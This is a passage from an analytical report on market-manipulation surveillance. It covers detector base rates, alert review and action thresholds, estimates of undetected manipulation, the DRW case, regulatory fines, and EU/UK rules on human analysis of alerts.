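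Here, 99% of alerts are false even though the false-positive rate is 1%, and the two figures are easy to confuse. Stefan Axelsson described this base-rate fallacy in a 2000 paper on software that detects computer intrusions. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that researchers in that field still had no clear understanding of what a low false-alarm rate entails.

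The same calculation is simpler in odds. The odds that an alert is right are the odds before the alert multiplied by r / f, the likelihood ratio. Here the ratio is 90, so odds of 1 to 9,999 become 90 to 9,999, or about 1 to 111. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) uses this relation to criticise tools that predict which US defendants will commit violence while awaiting trial. At a base rate of 1%, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of 99 for half of its flags to be right. A detector in the invented market, where the base rate is 1 in 10,000, needs a ratio of 9,999 to be right as often.

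Published manipulation detectors fall far short of that. Lin and Yang's spoofing detector has a ratio of about 13, and the autoencoder that Chen and Hybinette tested has one of about 6, assuming that every day the regulator didn't list was free of manipulation. Commercial systems may do better, but a single detector is very unlikely to supply all the evidence needed for a penalty.

Test data with too much manipulation can hide the problem, as in the earlier experiment on the SEC's complaint. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) reports a detector that finds 60% of suspicious accounts and flags 15% of the others, for a precision of 50%. But 20% of the accounts in its synthetic data are suspicious. If 1% were, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 4%. The paper acknowledges that precision would fall, and cites industry estimates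 that more than 95% of alerts from rule-based monitoring of money laundering and trading are false. Even a good detector would do no better at a low enough base rate, so such a figure doesn't show that the rules are bad.

Surveillance teams can partly control the base rate by choosing which trading to monitor most closely. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026), which concerns insider trading on the prediction market Polymarket, recommends that regulators consider a market's category, since inside information matters much more in some categories than in others. Suppose that half of the invented market's manipulation falls among 50,000 episodes near the close on the last day of a quarter. On those episodes alone, the detector with the 1% false-positive rate gives 45 true alerts and about 500 false ones, a precision of 8% with no change to the software. The gain may be smaller in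 practice, because honest funds also trade heavily at those times and could raise the false-positive rate. The other 50 manipulative episodes still need some monitoring.

### Adding a review

Suppose an analyst reviews all 10,089 alerts and keeps 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 81 true alerts and about 500 false ones, so precision rises from 0.9% to about 14%. But the analyst also dismisses nine manipulative episodes that the detector had found. A second review with the same error rates, based on new evidence, would leave about 73 true alerts and 25 false ones, a precision of about 74%.

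This arithmetic assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. Suppose 2,000 of the false alerts concern market makers that withdrew their quotes in a falling market and look just like spoofers on a chart of the order book. An analyst who sees only the chart might keep half of these alerts. If the analyst still keeps 5% of the other false alerts, about 1,400 false alerts remain and precision is 5.5%. An analyst who repeated the detector's test would keep every alert, and precision would stay at 0.9%.

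The 5% figure therefore has to come from testing reviewers on the detector's false alerts. Testing them on randomly chosen ordinary trading would overstate their accuracy, because it would include easy cases that the detector screens out before reviewers see them.

Checking a detector's alerts with a second model can be redundant. One variant of Chen and Hybinette's autoencoder adjusts its scores according to the likely state of the market. Over 454 days it flagged the same days as the plain version, so using it as a check would have removed none of the 31 alerts on unlisted days. A useful review uses information the detector didn't have, such as a longer trading record or the trader's own explanation.

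### When is the evidence strong enough to act?

Let P be the probability that a trader manipulated the market, B the benefit of acting against a guilty trader, and C the harm of acting against an innocent one. Acting has an expected value of P × B − (1 − P) × C, compared with doing nothing. This is positive when

P > C / (B + C).

The rule is best known from medicine. *The threshold model revisited* explains that Pauker and Kassirer developed it to find the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating a patient and not treating. With invented costs, the rule gives very different thresholds for two responses to an alert.

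| Action | Harm if innocent (C) | Benefit if guilty (B) | Act when P exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour's review | $50 | $20,000 | 0.25% |
| Freezing the account | $200,000 | $100,000 | 67% |

An alert with a 0.9% chance of being right is worth reviewing, because the review gains about $130 on average after its cost. Freezing the account on the same evidence would lose about $197,000 on average. A freeze would still lose money on average after the first review raises the chance to 14%. It becomes worthwhile only after the second review raises the chance to 74%.

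A review has value only if its result can change what happens next. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how Pauker and Kassirer added two thresholds for cases where a doctor can order an imperfect test before deciding. Their method gives thresholds of 10% and 95% for the freeze, ignoring the small cost of the review. Below 10%, one review with the error rates above cannot raise the probability of manipulation to the 67% needed for a freeze, and above 95%, it cannot bring the probability below 67%. An alert at 0.9% is well under the lower threshold, so its first review can justify opening a case and collecting more evidence, but not a freeze.

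The rule also shows how far to lower the detector's threshold when applied to the precision of the extra alerts, which is lower than the average. Suppose raising the threshold of the detector with the 1% false-positive rate cuts that rate to 0.1%, but also cuts recall from 90% to 60%. The detector now gives 60 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Going back to the lower threshold would add 30 true alerts and about 9,000 false ones, so only 0.33% of the added alerts would be right. That is still above the 0.25% needed for a review, so the lower threshold is worthwhile if analysts have the time. It would not be worthwhile if a review cost $100 instead of $50.

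All this requires a real probability, which a model's score often isn't. Engineers commonly train on data with far more manipulation than a real market has. If half of the training examples were manipulative, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in the training data, but only 9 to 9,999 in the invented market. That is a probability of about 0.09%, too low to justify even the cheap review. Changing the mix of training examples may not solve this, since *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* argues that it has little effect on the classifiers that some standard methods produce. Engineers can instead correct the exaggerated probabilities by rescaling the scores afterwards. But Pollanen proves that rescaling leaves the likelihood ratio at each threshold unchanged as long as it preserves the ranking, so the alert is no stronger as evidence.

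A more serious objection is that the rule can recommend harsh action on very weak evidence. Suppose a freeze would save $50 million from a pump-and-dump gang about to move its money abroad. With C still at $200,000, the threshold falls to 0.4%, so an alert with a 0.9% chance of being right is enough to justify a freeze. On average, about 110 innocent traders would lose access to their money for every guilty one. The rule allows this because it counts a large benefit to the victims as outweighing the harm to innocent traders, who never agreed to the exchange.

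One answer is that C is too low, because it leaves out the damage to a market in which anyone's account might be frozen on a guess. A better answer is to require a minimum probability that doesn't fall as the stakes rise, roughly as legal standards of proof do. Pollanen uses "more likely than not", or 50%, as a benchmark for detention, though only as an analogy, since detention law often sets no explicit probability. The cost rule is a good guide to which alerts an analyst should review, because a mistake there does little harm. For restrictions on traders, it works better alongside a minimum probability than on its own.

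### Ranking when reviewers are short of time

At half an hour each, 10,089 alerts would take about 5,000 hours to review, or roughly three years of one analyst's work. If the team has time for about 1,000, a random selection would include about nine of the 90 true alerts, while the highest-scoring 1,000 would include nearly 60, based on the recall figures above.

When analysts have limited time, the order of the alerts matters more than the exact cut-off. A fixed threshold produces too many alerts on a volatile day and leaves analysts idle on a quiet one, whereas a team with a ranked list can start at the top and stop when time runs out. Chen and Hybinette likewise call their own thresholds an operational choice, and write that in real use the cut-off would depend on how many of the ranked days staff could review.

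Ranking alerts by probability alone wastes some review time. Suppose one alert has a 5% chance of being right, involves a possible $10,000 of harm and takes half an hour to review. Another has a 1% chance, involves $1 million and takes two hours. The expected harm is $1,000 per hour of review for the first and $5,000 for the second, so the less probable alert should come first.

AUC, the usual measure of ranking quality, is a poor guide to accuracy at the top of the list. For one US share, Chen and Hybinette reached an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a day of alleged manipulation outranked another day 91% of the time. In the invented market, a detector with that AUC would rank an average of 90,000 ordinary episodes above each manipulative one. The detector might still be useful, because a few very badly ranked manipulative episodes could account for much of that average, but we can't tell from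 the AUC alone. It is more useful to know how many of the top-ranked items are right. For the US share, 11 of the 17 highest-ranked days were days of alleged manipulation.

One drawback of ranking is that the standard for review changes from day to day. Analysts may examine conduct on a quiet day that they would never reach during a crash, which helps manipulators who use volatile days as cover. A team can limit this by reserving some time for lower-ranked alerts and by recording the alerts it didn't reach as unreviewed instead of closing them.

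### How common is manipulation in real markets?

The invented base rate of 1 in 10,000 could be far too low or too high. In the most careful estimate, *Stock Price Manipulation* (Comerton-Forde and Putniņš, 2014) estimated that manipulators had interfered with 1.08% to 1.14% of stocks' daily closing prices on four US and Canadian exchanges. Authorities had prosecuted manipulation of only 0.004% of those prices. For every prosecuted instance, roughly 308 to 326 went undetected or unprosecuted.

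They estimated undetected cases by modelling manipulation and detection together. Their example has 100 people, half with a high IQ and half with a low one. In each half, ten people are unusually willing to take risks, and these ten are the manipulators. Regulators catch nine of the ten with a low IQ but only one of the ten with a high IQ, so counting known cases gives a rate of 10% instead of the true 20%. But 90% of the risk-takers in the low-IQ half are known manipulators. Applying that rate to the ten risk-takers in the high-IQ half gives nine manipulators there and raises the overall estimate to 18%.

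The method needs at least one variable that affects manipulation but not detection, or the reverse. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš used the timing of events to find such variables. An unusual price jump at the close, or a reversal the next morning, can attract a regulator's attention, but a manipulator has not yet seen it when deciding whether to act. Other variables, such as how many analysts follow the share and whether it is the end of a quarter, help to predict manipulation.

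The share of alerts we should expect to be correct depends heavily on the estimated rate of manipulation. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 0.4% if only the prosecuted closing prices were manipulated, and about 50% if 1.1% of closing prices were. A regulator who used the prosecution rate as the base rate would greatly underestimate how many alerts are correct.

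Still, the 50% figure is probably too optimistic. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš found that the days most likely to involve manipulation, according to their model, looked much like other days at the close. For the top 1% of days, they estimated a 0.06% chance that surveillance would directly detect any manipulation, compared with 4.5% for the other days. A detector based on unusual closing prices is unlikely to catch 90% of manipulation if the manipulation looks normal.

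The estimate also rests on little evidence. The 184 prosecuted instances came from only eight legal cases, and the last took place in 2005. The model was good at predicting prosecuted cases that the researchers had left out, but that can't confirm how many cases went unprosecuted. The model also treats detection and prosecution as one step, so manipulation that a regulator noticed and handled with a quiet warning counts as missed. *The determinants and frequency of closing price manipulation and its detection*, a conference abstract that appears to describe an earlier version of the study, gave a range of 1.8% to 3.6%. About 1% is a reasonable rough figure for those exchanges at that time, but it may not hold for today's markets.

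The gap between actual and prosecuted cases also varies by offence. Patel and Putniņš (2021), in *How much insider trading happens in stock markets?*, used a similar approach and estimated that there are at least four times as many cases of illegal insider trading as prosecutions. Although four is a minimum, it is so far below 300 that a multiplier for one kind of misconduct can't be assumed to apply to another.

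Brogaard, Li and Yang (2023) studied spoofing in *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?*, using records that identified each trader in 127 Canadian shares in 2010 and 2011. They counted an order as attempted spoofing if it improved on the best price, was larger than an order the same trader had placed on the other side within the previous second, and disappeared within a second after that other order traded or was cancelled. They also required that the trader had not traded in the false order's direction during the second it was placed. There were on average 128 attempts per share per day, about five of which got the genuine order filled. The medians were four and zero, so a few very active days raised the averages.

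The base rate of manipulation depends heavily on whether a detector scores whole days or single orders, even in the same market. At least half of the days in this sample contained several suspected attempts, but these attempts made up an average of only 0.05% of order volume.

Brogaard and colleagues could not observe intent, so these counts come from a strict alert rule, which they expect to undercount. It would miss the spoofer in this report's first example, whose false buy orders were all below the best price. It could also count an honest trader who changed her mind quickly. In the five days after the SEC announced manipulation cases, successful attempts fell in shares that also traded in the US, relative to shares listed only in Canada. This is some evidence that the rule captures real misconduct, but honest traders might also have become more cautious, so it doesn't establish how many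 of the attempts were spoofing.

### Measuring precision and recall

A firm can easily count its alerts, but to measure precision it must also know which ones were right. Usually its only evidence is the analyst's decision, which few firms recheck. In the invented market, the first review closes 9,508 alerts, nine of which concern real manipulation. Unless somebody rechecks them, the firm will record all nine as false positives, and a model trained on those records will learn to treat such trading as ordinary. A second analyst would expose some of these mistakes by rechecking a random sample of closed alerts without seeing the first decision.

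Outsiders know even less about how alerts turn out. *Not All Family Firms Are Alike* (2026) uses alerts from Nasdaq's SMARTS surveillance software, which compares each half-hour of trading with the same half-hour over the previous 30 trading days. The researchers couldn't see what happened to individual alerts, so they call the alerts "surveillance flags" rather than manipulation. Enforcement records are not a neutral substitute, because research cited in the paper links the SEC's choice of cases to geography, political connections and officials' career incentives.

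Recall is harder to measure than precision because the missed cases lie in trading that nobody examined. Reviewing a sample of episodes that scored below the threshold can partly help, but a simple random sample is almost useless when manipulation is this rare. The detector with the 1% false-positive rate leaves 989,911 episodes unflagged, ten of them manipulative. If analysts checked 1,000 of these at random, they would almost certainly find no manipulation. By the usual statistical rule, that result is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%, or nearly 3,000 missed episodes, so from that sample alone the detector's recall could be anywhere between 3% and 100%.

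Sampling more heavily just below the threshold is far more efficient. Suppose the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged episodes contain five of the ten manipulative episodes the detector missed. A random sample of 2,000 from this group would include one manipulative episode on average, about fifty times as many as 2,000 drawn from all unflagged trading. The team has checked a fifth of the group, so it multiplies the number it finds by five to estimate the group's total.

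Reviewers' errors can greatly inflate this estimate. If they wrongly judge 5% of honest episodes to be manipulative, the 2,000 checks will produce about 100 false discoveries alongside the one real case, and multiplying by five would suggest that the detector had missed about 500 manipulative episodes instead of five. The sampled episodes that look suspicious therefore need a full investigation before they are counted as missed manipulation, which makes the exercise expensive.

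Sampling near the threshold also cannot find manipulation that the detector scores as clearly normal. For example, *AIMM* (2025), an earlier version of Neela's program described above, missed three manipulated days whose combined scores fell below its cut-off of 0.5 despite some suspicious features. In one case, ordinary-looking market activity lowered the combined score even though there were warning signs on social media. The paper suggests raising the score when any single signal is extreme.

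As well as episodes just below the threshold, a team can sample some with one extreme signal and some chosen without using the detector's score. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš's results suggest looking for closing-price manipulation at the end of a month or quarter, in shares that few analysts cover and that have low to moderate trading activity.

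## What do false alerts and missed cases cost?

An analyst can close a false alert in about half an hour, but if the alert becomes a case, an innocent trader can face years of litigation. When a case is missed, the people who traded at false prices lose money, and sometimes so does the firm that should have been monitoring the trading. Firms pay for the reviews and any fines but bear little of the harm to a wrongly suspected customer, so they have a reason to prefer too many alerts to too few.

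### Analysts' time and backlogs

In the invented market of the previous section, the detector with a 1% false-positive rate raised 10,089 alerts. Each half-hour review costs $50, so reviewing them all costs about $500,000. The analyst keeps 81 true alerts, so each one costs about $6,200 to find.

Real costs depend on how many alerts analysts close without action, and solid figures for that are scarce. The 95% industry estimate mentioned earlier isn't specific to trading. *Report on Suspicious Transaction and Order Reports (STORs)* (2025), from the EU's securities markets authority, ESMA, counts the reports that reach regulators but not the alerts behind them. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs its own surveillance and has no target for the share of alerts that should lead to further action. It wrote in a freedom-of-information reply, *Information on insider dealing* (2023), that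 it was comfortable with various levels of false positives, and that one case may come from a single alert or from dozens of alerts and STORs.

The burden is heavy according to surveys, but most of them come from companies with something to sell. The Full FX's *Survey Sees Compliance “Alert Fatigue”* covers a survey from Eventus, a surveillance vendor. In an industry survey on the website LiquidityFinder, most respondents expected more alerts, especially for order-book manipulation, and the time spent on false positives had become a bigger problem over the previous year.

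Averages can also obscure backlogs. Suppose a team can review 45 alerts a day and normally receives 40. If 200 arrive on one volatile day, 155 are left unreviewed. With five reviews a day to spare, the team needs 31 trading days, about six weeks, to catch up. If it reviews alerts in the order they arrive, a true alert that comes in the next morning waits more than three trading days, and a pump-and-dump gang could have moved its money abroad by then.

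### What an accusation costs: the DRW case

DRW, a Chicago trading firm founded and run by Don Wilson, built a position of more than $300 million in a futures contract on interest-rate swaps in August and September 2010. The position gained value when rates rose. Each day the clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers, moved cash from the losing side to the winning side. DRW noticed that buyers would receive this cash when rates had risen and could reinvest it at the higher rates, while sellers would receive it when rates had fallen. Some clearing houses adjust their payments to remove this advantage, but this one did not. According to a law firm's summary of the judgment, *District Court Rules That Where Bids Have an Underlying Legitimate Economic Rationale* (Liman, Hou and colleagues, 2018), DRW concluded that the contract was worth much more than an ordinary swap, yet it had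 paid only two or three hundredths of a percentage point more.

The daily payments depended on a settlement price, which the clearing house based mainly on the midpoint of bids and offers in the last 15 minutes of the day, even if nobody had traded. Between 24 January and 12 August 2011, DRW placed 2,895 bids, 61% of them in those 15 minutes. None led to a trade, but 1,024 were used to calculate the settlement price, which increased what DRW received on its existing position. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) called this manipulation.

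The CFTC sued DRW and Wilson in November 2013, seeking penalties, repayment of profits and trading bans (CFTC, 2013). By the four-day trial in December 2016, the agency wanted a lifetime ban, which could have threatened the firm's survival, according to BloombergQuint's *DRW Judge Presses Trader for More Than ‘Vague’ Recollection* (2016). Judge Richard Sullivan dismissed the case on 30 November 2018, five years after it began and more than seven years after the last bid.

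To prove manipulation under the provisions it relied on, the CFTC had to show that the price was artificial, meaning that it did not reflect supply and demand. The agency argued that any price DRW's bids had influenced was artificial because DRW had meant to influence it. Sullivan rejected this argument as circular. Taken to its conclusion, the argument would stop anyone with an open position from bidding for more. He found no evidence that DRW had made a bid it thought might be unprofitable or had broken an exchange rule. The CFTC had also offered no credible estimate of what the contract was worth.

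Other evidence supported DRW's valuation. In February 2011 the broker MF Global agreed to trade with DRW at well above the ordinary swap rate. The clearing house couldn't process the trade, and MF Global backed out and paid DRW $850,000 to settle the dispute. Jefferies, an investment bank on the losing side of DRW's position, later conceded that it had closed out at prices in line with its own experts' valuations.

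The CFTC made a mistake of legal theory that better surveillance software wouldn't have prevented. Skadden (2018) noted that both sides agreed DRW knew its bids would raise the settlement price. Software that looks for marking the close would have been right to flag the bids, since they clustered in the closing window and came from a trader with a position tied to the closing price. Jefferies had in any case complained to the CFTC directly. The agency lacked a valuation of the contract, which no order record contains. The ruling's reach is also limited, because Liman and colleagues point out that the CFTC could challenge similar trading under newer provisions, including one on disorderly trading at the close.

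Wilson said in CoinDesk's *Who's Afraid of Gary Gensler?* (2024) that winning had cost DRW a lot of money, which a firm of its size could afford, but the interview doesn't include a figure. Lost business is even harder to estimate, because nobody sees the trades that nervous counterparties took elsewhere. They can leave as soon as they read the complaint, years before a judge rules on it.

A smaller firm might not fight at all. Suppose a regulator offers to settle for $3 million, while a trial would cost the firm $5 million in legal fees and carry a 20% chance of losing and paying a $10 million penalty. Fighting would cost $7 million on average, so even an innocent firm that expects to win would save money by settling. Skadden observed that few of the CFTC's price-manipulation cases ever go to trial. The firms that settled weren't necessarily innocent, but courts seldom test the theories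 behind these cases, and counting the CFTC's courtroom defeats would understate the number of wrongful penalties.

### How wrongful penalties weaken deterrence

Punishing innocent people also gives everyone less reason to obey the law. Ivan Png made this point about court errors in 1986, and Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell developed it in a 1994 paper on the accuracy of legal decisions. A trader deciding whether to manipulate compares the expected penalty for manipulating with the expected penalty for trading honestly. Only the difference deters:

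deterrence = (chance of a penalty if guilty − chance of a penalty if innocent) × penalty.

With an invented penalty of $100,000, wrongful penalties and missed cases do equal damage.

| | Chance of a penalty if guilty | Chance of a penalty if innocent | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wrongful penalties | 30% | 0% | $30,000 |
| Some wrongful penalties | 30% | 10% | $20,000 |
| More missed cases | 20% | 0% | $20,000 |

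A trader who could make $25,000 from manipulation would stay honest in the first row but not in the other two. A larger penalty could restore the lost deterrence. At $150,000, deterrence in the second row would match that in the first, but an honest trader would then expect to lose $15,000 to wrongful penalties and might do better to leave the market.

When manipulation is rare, wrongful penalties barely weaken most traders' incentive to stay honest. Suppose that every alert that survives both reviews in the invented market leads to a penalty. About a quarter of the penalties (25 of 98) are then wrongful. But a manipulative episode has a 73% chance of a penalty and an honest one has a chance of about 0.0025%, so the average trader has almost as much reason to stay honest as if there were no wrongful penalties. The harm is concentrated among traders whose honest business looks like manipulation.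 If all 25 wrongful penalties come from 100 episodes in which market makers withdrew their quotes in a falling market, each of those episodes had a 25% chance of a penalty. These firms, which have the speed and skill to spoof, then lose much of their reason to stay honest.

Honest traders may also quote less. Exchanges and lobby groups filed a brief supporting DRW, according to a Financial Times item on the firm's website, DRW's *Don Wilson trading company argues its case rather than settling with CFTC* (2016). Mondaq's *District Court Judge Rejects CFTC Manipulative Intent Standard* quotes outside parties in the case, who argued that whenever a market maker improves its price, it intends to affect the market price. If that intent were enough for liability, ordinary competition would be risky. The argument is persuasive, but it comes from interested parties and doesn't measure any loss of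 liquidity. Brogaard and colleagues come closest to a measurement. They found that suspected spoofing fell after SEC announcements, which may partly reflect honest traders' caution.

The DRW contract is an extreme example of what a market could lose. By the CFTC's own account, there were 118 trading days with no trades on the exchange, and DRW placed every electronic bid. Sullivan agreed that the bids helped the market find a price, though bids that nobody accepted may not have been worth much to anyone else.

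### Losses from missed cases

When manipulation succeeds, somebody usually trades at the wrong price. In the earlier example of marking the close, whoever sold the derivative lost the $3,000 that the manipulator gained. A fund that held a million of the shares, each overvalued by three cents, would overstate its assets by $30,000 that evening, and anyone who bought into the fund would overpay slightly. Jefferies could see that it was paying DRW every day and complained, but the fund's investors would probably never notice.

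Professional traders pass on some of their losses. If a market maker loses two cents a share on the 5% of its volume that it trades with manipulators, it has to earn about a tenth of a cent more on each remaining share to break even. Its honest customers pay for this through a wider gap between the buying and selling price. Investors who believe that prices are rigged may stay out of the market, which makes it more expensive for companies to raise money.

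Pump-and-dumps cause larger and more visible losses. In the scheme described earlier, US authorities seized over $200 million. SEC (2026) reported 13 trading suspensions in the year to September 2026 over suspected manipulation of shares in Asia-based companies. The agency also returned about $731 million to more than 250,000 investors that year, or roughly $2,900 each on average. The total covers every kind of violation and includes only money the agency recovered, so it can't be used to estimate losses from manipulation.

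The cost of a miss also depends on whether the detector gets another chance to catch the manipulator. Suppose a spoofer makes $5,000 a day, and the detector has a 10% chance of catching each day's trading. On average, the first alert comes on the tenth day, after $50,000 of gains. With 50% recall, it would come on the second day, after $10,000. Low recall is therefore tolerable for conduct that manipulators repeat, as Coscia did tens of thousands of times, but much less so for a pump-and-dump that ends in one afternoon.

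This reasoning fails if the detector misses every episode for the same reason. According to A-Team Insight, an FCA review of nine investment banks, published in 2024, found that missing data feeds, coding errors and neglected changes to settings can stop alerts for years. If a venue's data never reach the software, a spoofer there can carry on indefinitely. Missing alerts are also harder to notice than false positives, which analysts see every day.

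A steady flow of reports can hide such gaps. ESMA found that in 2024, 85% of notifications to regulators in the European Economic Area concerned shares and only 4% concerned bonds. Bonds may attract less manipulation, but weaker detection could also explain part of the difference. Euromoney's *UK regulation*, an older opinion piece, reports that the FCA criticised firms that used price-based alerts for bonds which traders follow mainly by yield.

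### Penalties for weak surveillance

Regulators fine firms for gaps in surveillance even when they identify no manipulation that the firms missed. In March 2024 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises large US banks, fined JPMorgan $250 million because its surveillance program didn't cover all its trading venues and lacked adequate data controls (OCC, 2024). The Federal Reserve fined the bank another $98.2 million. JPMorgan had failed to monitor billions of instances of trading activity on at least 30 venues, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan fined $348M for falling short on trading surveillance* (2024). Neither regulator cited misconduct or direct harm to customers (Lambert, *JP Morgan Fined for Trading Platform Surveillance Gaps*, 2024).

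The CFTC then imposed a $200 million penalty, with a $100 million credit for payments to the other two regulators (CFTC, 2024), which brought the total to about $448 million. JPMorgan had disclosed the problem itself, and the CFTC first demanded $300 million, according to *JPMorgan resolves trade surveillance matter with the CFTC for $100 million* by Davis Polk, the bank's lawyers. But in a statement on the case, the CFTC noted that it had already issued an order in 2020 over surveillance failures at JPMorgan between 2008 and 2016.

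In a much smaller British case from March 2026, the FCA fined Dinosaur Merchant Bank £338,000, after a 30% discount for settling. The bank sold contracts for difference, which pay out the change in an asset's price. In the months after it introduced a new order system in June 2024, trades worth about $3.05 billion bypassed its automated surveillance. The bank noticed in October but didn't properly fix the problem until May 2025. The FCA said only that market abuse could have gone undetected.

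Fining a firm for the surveillance gap itself makes sense, because nobody can count the manipulation in trading that nobody watched. But the fine may bear little relation to any harm. The fault at both JPMorgan and Dinosaur was missing data, which lower alert thresholds would not have fixed. Neither regulator's announcement criticised the bank for setting its thresholds too high, so the obvious lesson for other firms is to check that data from every venue reach the surveillance software.

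### Why firms prefer too many alerts

Even so, a compliance manager who fears such a fine has good reason to lower them. By the action rule of the previous section, a $50 review is worthwhile when an alert has more than about a 0.25% chance of being right. Suppose each manipulative episode that the firm misses has a 5% chance of leading to a $1 million fine. A miss then costs the firm $50,000 on average, so the firm will want to review any alert with more than a 0.1% chance of being right. Reviews of alerts between 0.1% and 0.25% protect the firm but cost more than they are worth to the market. The expected fine is then too large, but it can also be too small. If the chance of a fine were only 0.5%, a miss would cost the firm $5,000 on average, and the firm would ignore alerts below 1%, including many that deserve a review.

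The problem of false alerts is worse when someone other than the broker pays for them. A broker might earn $600 a year from a customer who has a 2% chance of being a manipulator. If each missed manipulator costs the broker $50,000, keeping the customer costs it $1,000 on average. The broker therefore gains by closing the account, even though the customer is 98% likely to be innocent and may lose far more than $600.

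*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models how such incentives affect the information that regulators receive from banks about suspected money laundering. A bank pays to monitor a transfer and gets an imperfect signal of whether it is legitimate. The bank then files a short report or nothing, and the government decides how hard to investigate. The government fines the bank if it proves laundering in a transfer that the bank didn't report, but never fines a bank for reporting a legitimate transfer.

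If 100 of 1,000 transfers are laundering and a signal is right 80% of the time, it marks 260 transfers as suspicious, of which 80 are laundering and 180 are honest. In the model, the government investigates each transfer in proportion to the probability that it is laundering. With suitable invented costs, the government finds out whether a transfer is laundering for 62% of reported transfers and 5% of the others.

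| | Bank reports only suspicious transfers | Bank reports everything |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 260 | 1,000 |
| Share of reports that concern laundering | 31% | 10% |
| Transfers about which the government finds the truth | 200 | 200 |
| Laundering cases prosecuted | 50 | 20 |

The government resolves as many transfers as before but prosecutes fewer than half as many launderers, because reports on every transfer don't help it distinguish laundering from legitimate transfers.

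A high enough fine pushes the bank into this. An unsuspicious transfer has a 2.7% chance of being laundering, and the government has a 5.4% chance of finding out. The bank will report it anyway if

fine > cost of a report / (2.7% × 5.4%).

If a report costs $100, the bank reports everything once the fine exceeds about $68,000. If monitoring costs $50 a transfer, a fine below about $18,000 is too small to make the bank monitor at all. Prosecutions therefore rise with the fine at first and then fall. Another result is that the fine should go down when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate harder, which already makes a missed report riskier for the bank. Takáts's remedies include lower fines, a fine-free period for banks that report well, and a fee for each report.

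Takáts found that US data fitted the model. Fines rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The number of reports banks filed grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year after 2001, while prosecutions peaked in 1999. But these are national totals for only a few years, and prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases. By contrast, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks before and after inspections and found that inspections led to more reports, and not only to more low-quality ones. Both findings can be right, because in the model pressure helps until it becomes excessive.

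Takáts's model applies only partly to STORs. Firms that report suspected market abuse face the same one-sided penalties, and regulators rely heavily on their reports. Over 70% of the FCA's market-abuse investigations start from STORs, according to *The FCA Calls for Proactive Surveillance and Timely STOR Submissions* by ACA Group, a compliance consultancy. But the model assumes that nobody can verify the bank's signal afterwards, whereas a securities regulator can check a STOR against order and trade records. EU brokers also need a reasonable suspicion before they must report.

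There doesn't seem to be a flood of reports either. Regulators in the European Economic Area received 5,981 STORs in 2024, 8% fewer than in 2023. In the US, by contrast, reports of suspected laundering from all institutions grew by about 121,000 a year after 2001, partly because more types of business had to file them. If each STOR took one person a full day to review, the 2024 reports would occupy about 29 people for a year across 30 countries, though Germany received 30% of them. Authorities also forwarded 2,154 STORs to one another or to regulators outside the area, so some reports take up more than one regulator's time. ESMA's figures don't show how many STORs led to a case, and even a modest number of reports could include many poor ones. But the FCA says that the number of STORs a firm submits typically rises or falls after FCA supervisors have worked with it, which suggests that supervision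 doesn't always push firms to report more.

In trade surveillance, the crying-wolf problem is therefore more likely to arise inside the firm, between the software and the analyst. The cost of each review should act like Takáts's reporting fee, since a firm that lowers its alert threshold has to pay for the extra reviews. But the firm can avoid most of that cost by reviewing faster. At two minutes an alert instead of thirty, reviewing the 10,089 alerts in the invented market would cost about $34,000 instead of $500,000, and the firm could still tell its regulator that an analyst had looked at every one.

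## What has to happen between an alert and a penalty?

In the EU and the UK, a firm's staff must analyse suspicious trading before the firm reports it to the regulator, and somebody who did not gather the evidence must decide on any official penalty. US law has similar stages, though exchanges and FINRA run more of them. None of these rules sets a minimum time for reviewing an alert, so a firm that spends two minutes on each one may be within the law. A broker that closes a customer's account because of an alert can skip most of these stages.

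### Human analysis in EU and UK law

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/957* (2016) sets out the detailed duties of EU brokers and trading venues. Their systems must be able to analyse every order and trade, including cancelled and rejected orders, and must produce alerts for activity that needs further analysis. Article 3 also requires "an appropriate level of human analysis" in monitoring and detection. Firms must keep records for five years of what they examined and why they did or didn't send the regulator a STOR. The UK kept these rules when it left the EU. In September 2026, the UK version of Article 3 had the same wording, although that version may omit amendments by the FCA.

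The regulation does not define an appropriate level. It calls for trained staff, systems in proportion to the firm's business, and an audit and internal review at least once a year. It does not specify whether a person must read every alert, how long a review should take, or whether the person who set the thresholds may also review the alerts.

The duty applies to the firm's procedures as a whole and not expressly to each alert. Suppose software scores 1,000 alerts, closes the lowest 900 and passes 100 to an analyst. That process includes human analysis, but whether it includes enough depends on how well someone has tested the 900 closures. A firm that forwarded all 1,000 alerts to the regulator would be in a worse legal position, because the regulation's preamble rules this out and states that firms should judge case by case whether there are reasonable grounds for suspicion.

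The record-keeping rule has a similar gap, since it covers orders and trades that the firm has "examined". A firm might argue that nobody examined the 900, and so keep no record of why it closed them. That would be a poor reading, because the preamble treats past closures as material for improving the system, but the wording allows it.

Outsourcing is more tightly regulated. A broker may delegate monitoring and detection to another company in its group. It may delegate only the data analysis and the generation of alerts to an outside provider, and it must keep enough expertise to judge the provider's work. On a plain reading, a broker can buy software that raises alerts but cannot let the vendor judge them, so it is unclear whether products that also close alerts are allowed. Some brokers may lack the required expertise. In a 2024 survey covering all uses of AI by UK financial firms, 46%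 of firms had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, according to the FCA's *Wholesale Markets Regulatory Priorities* (2026).

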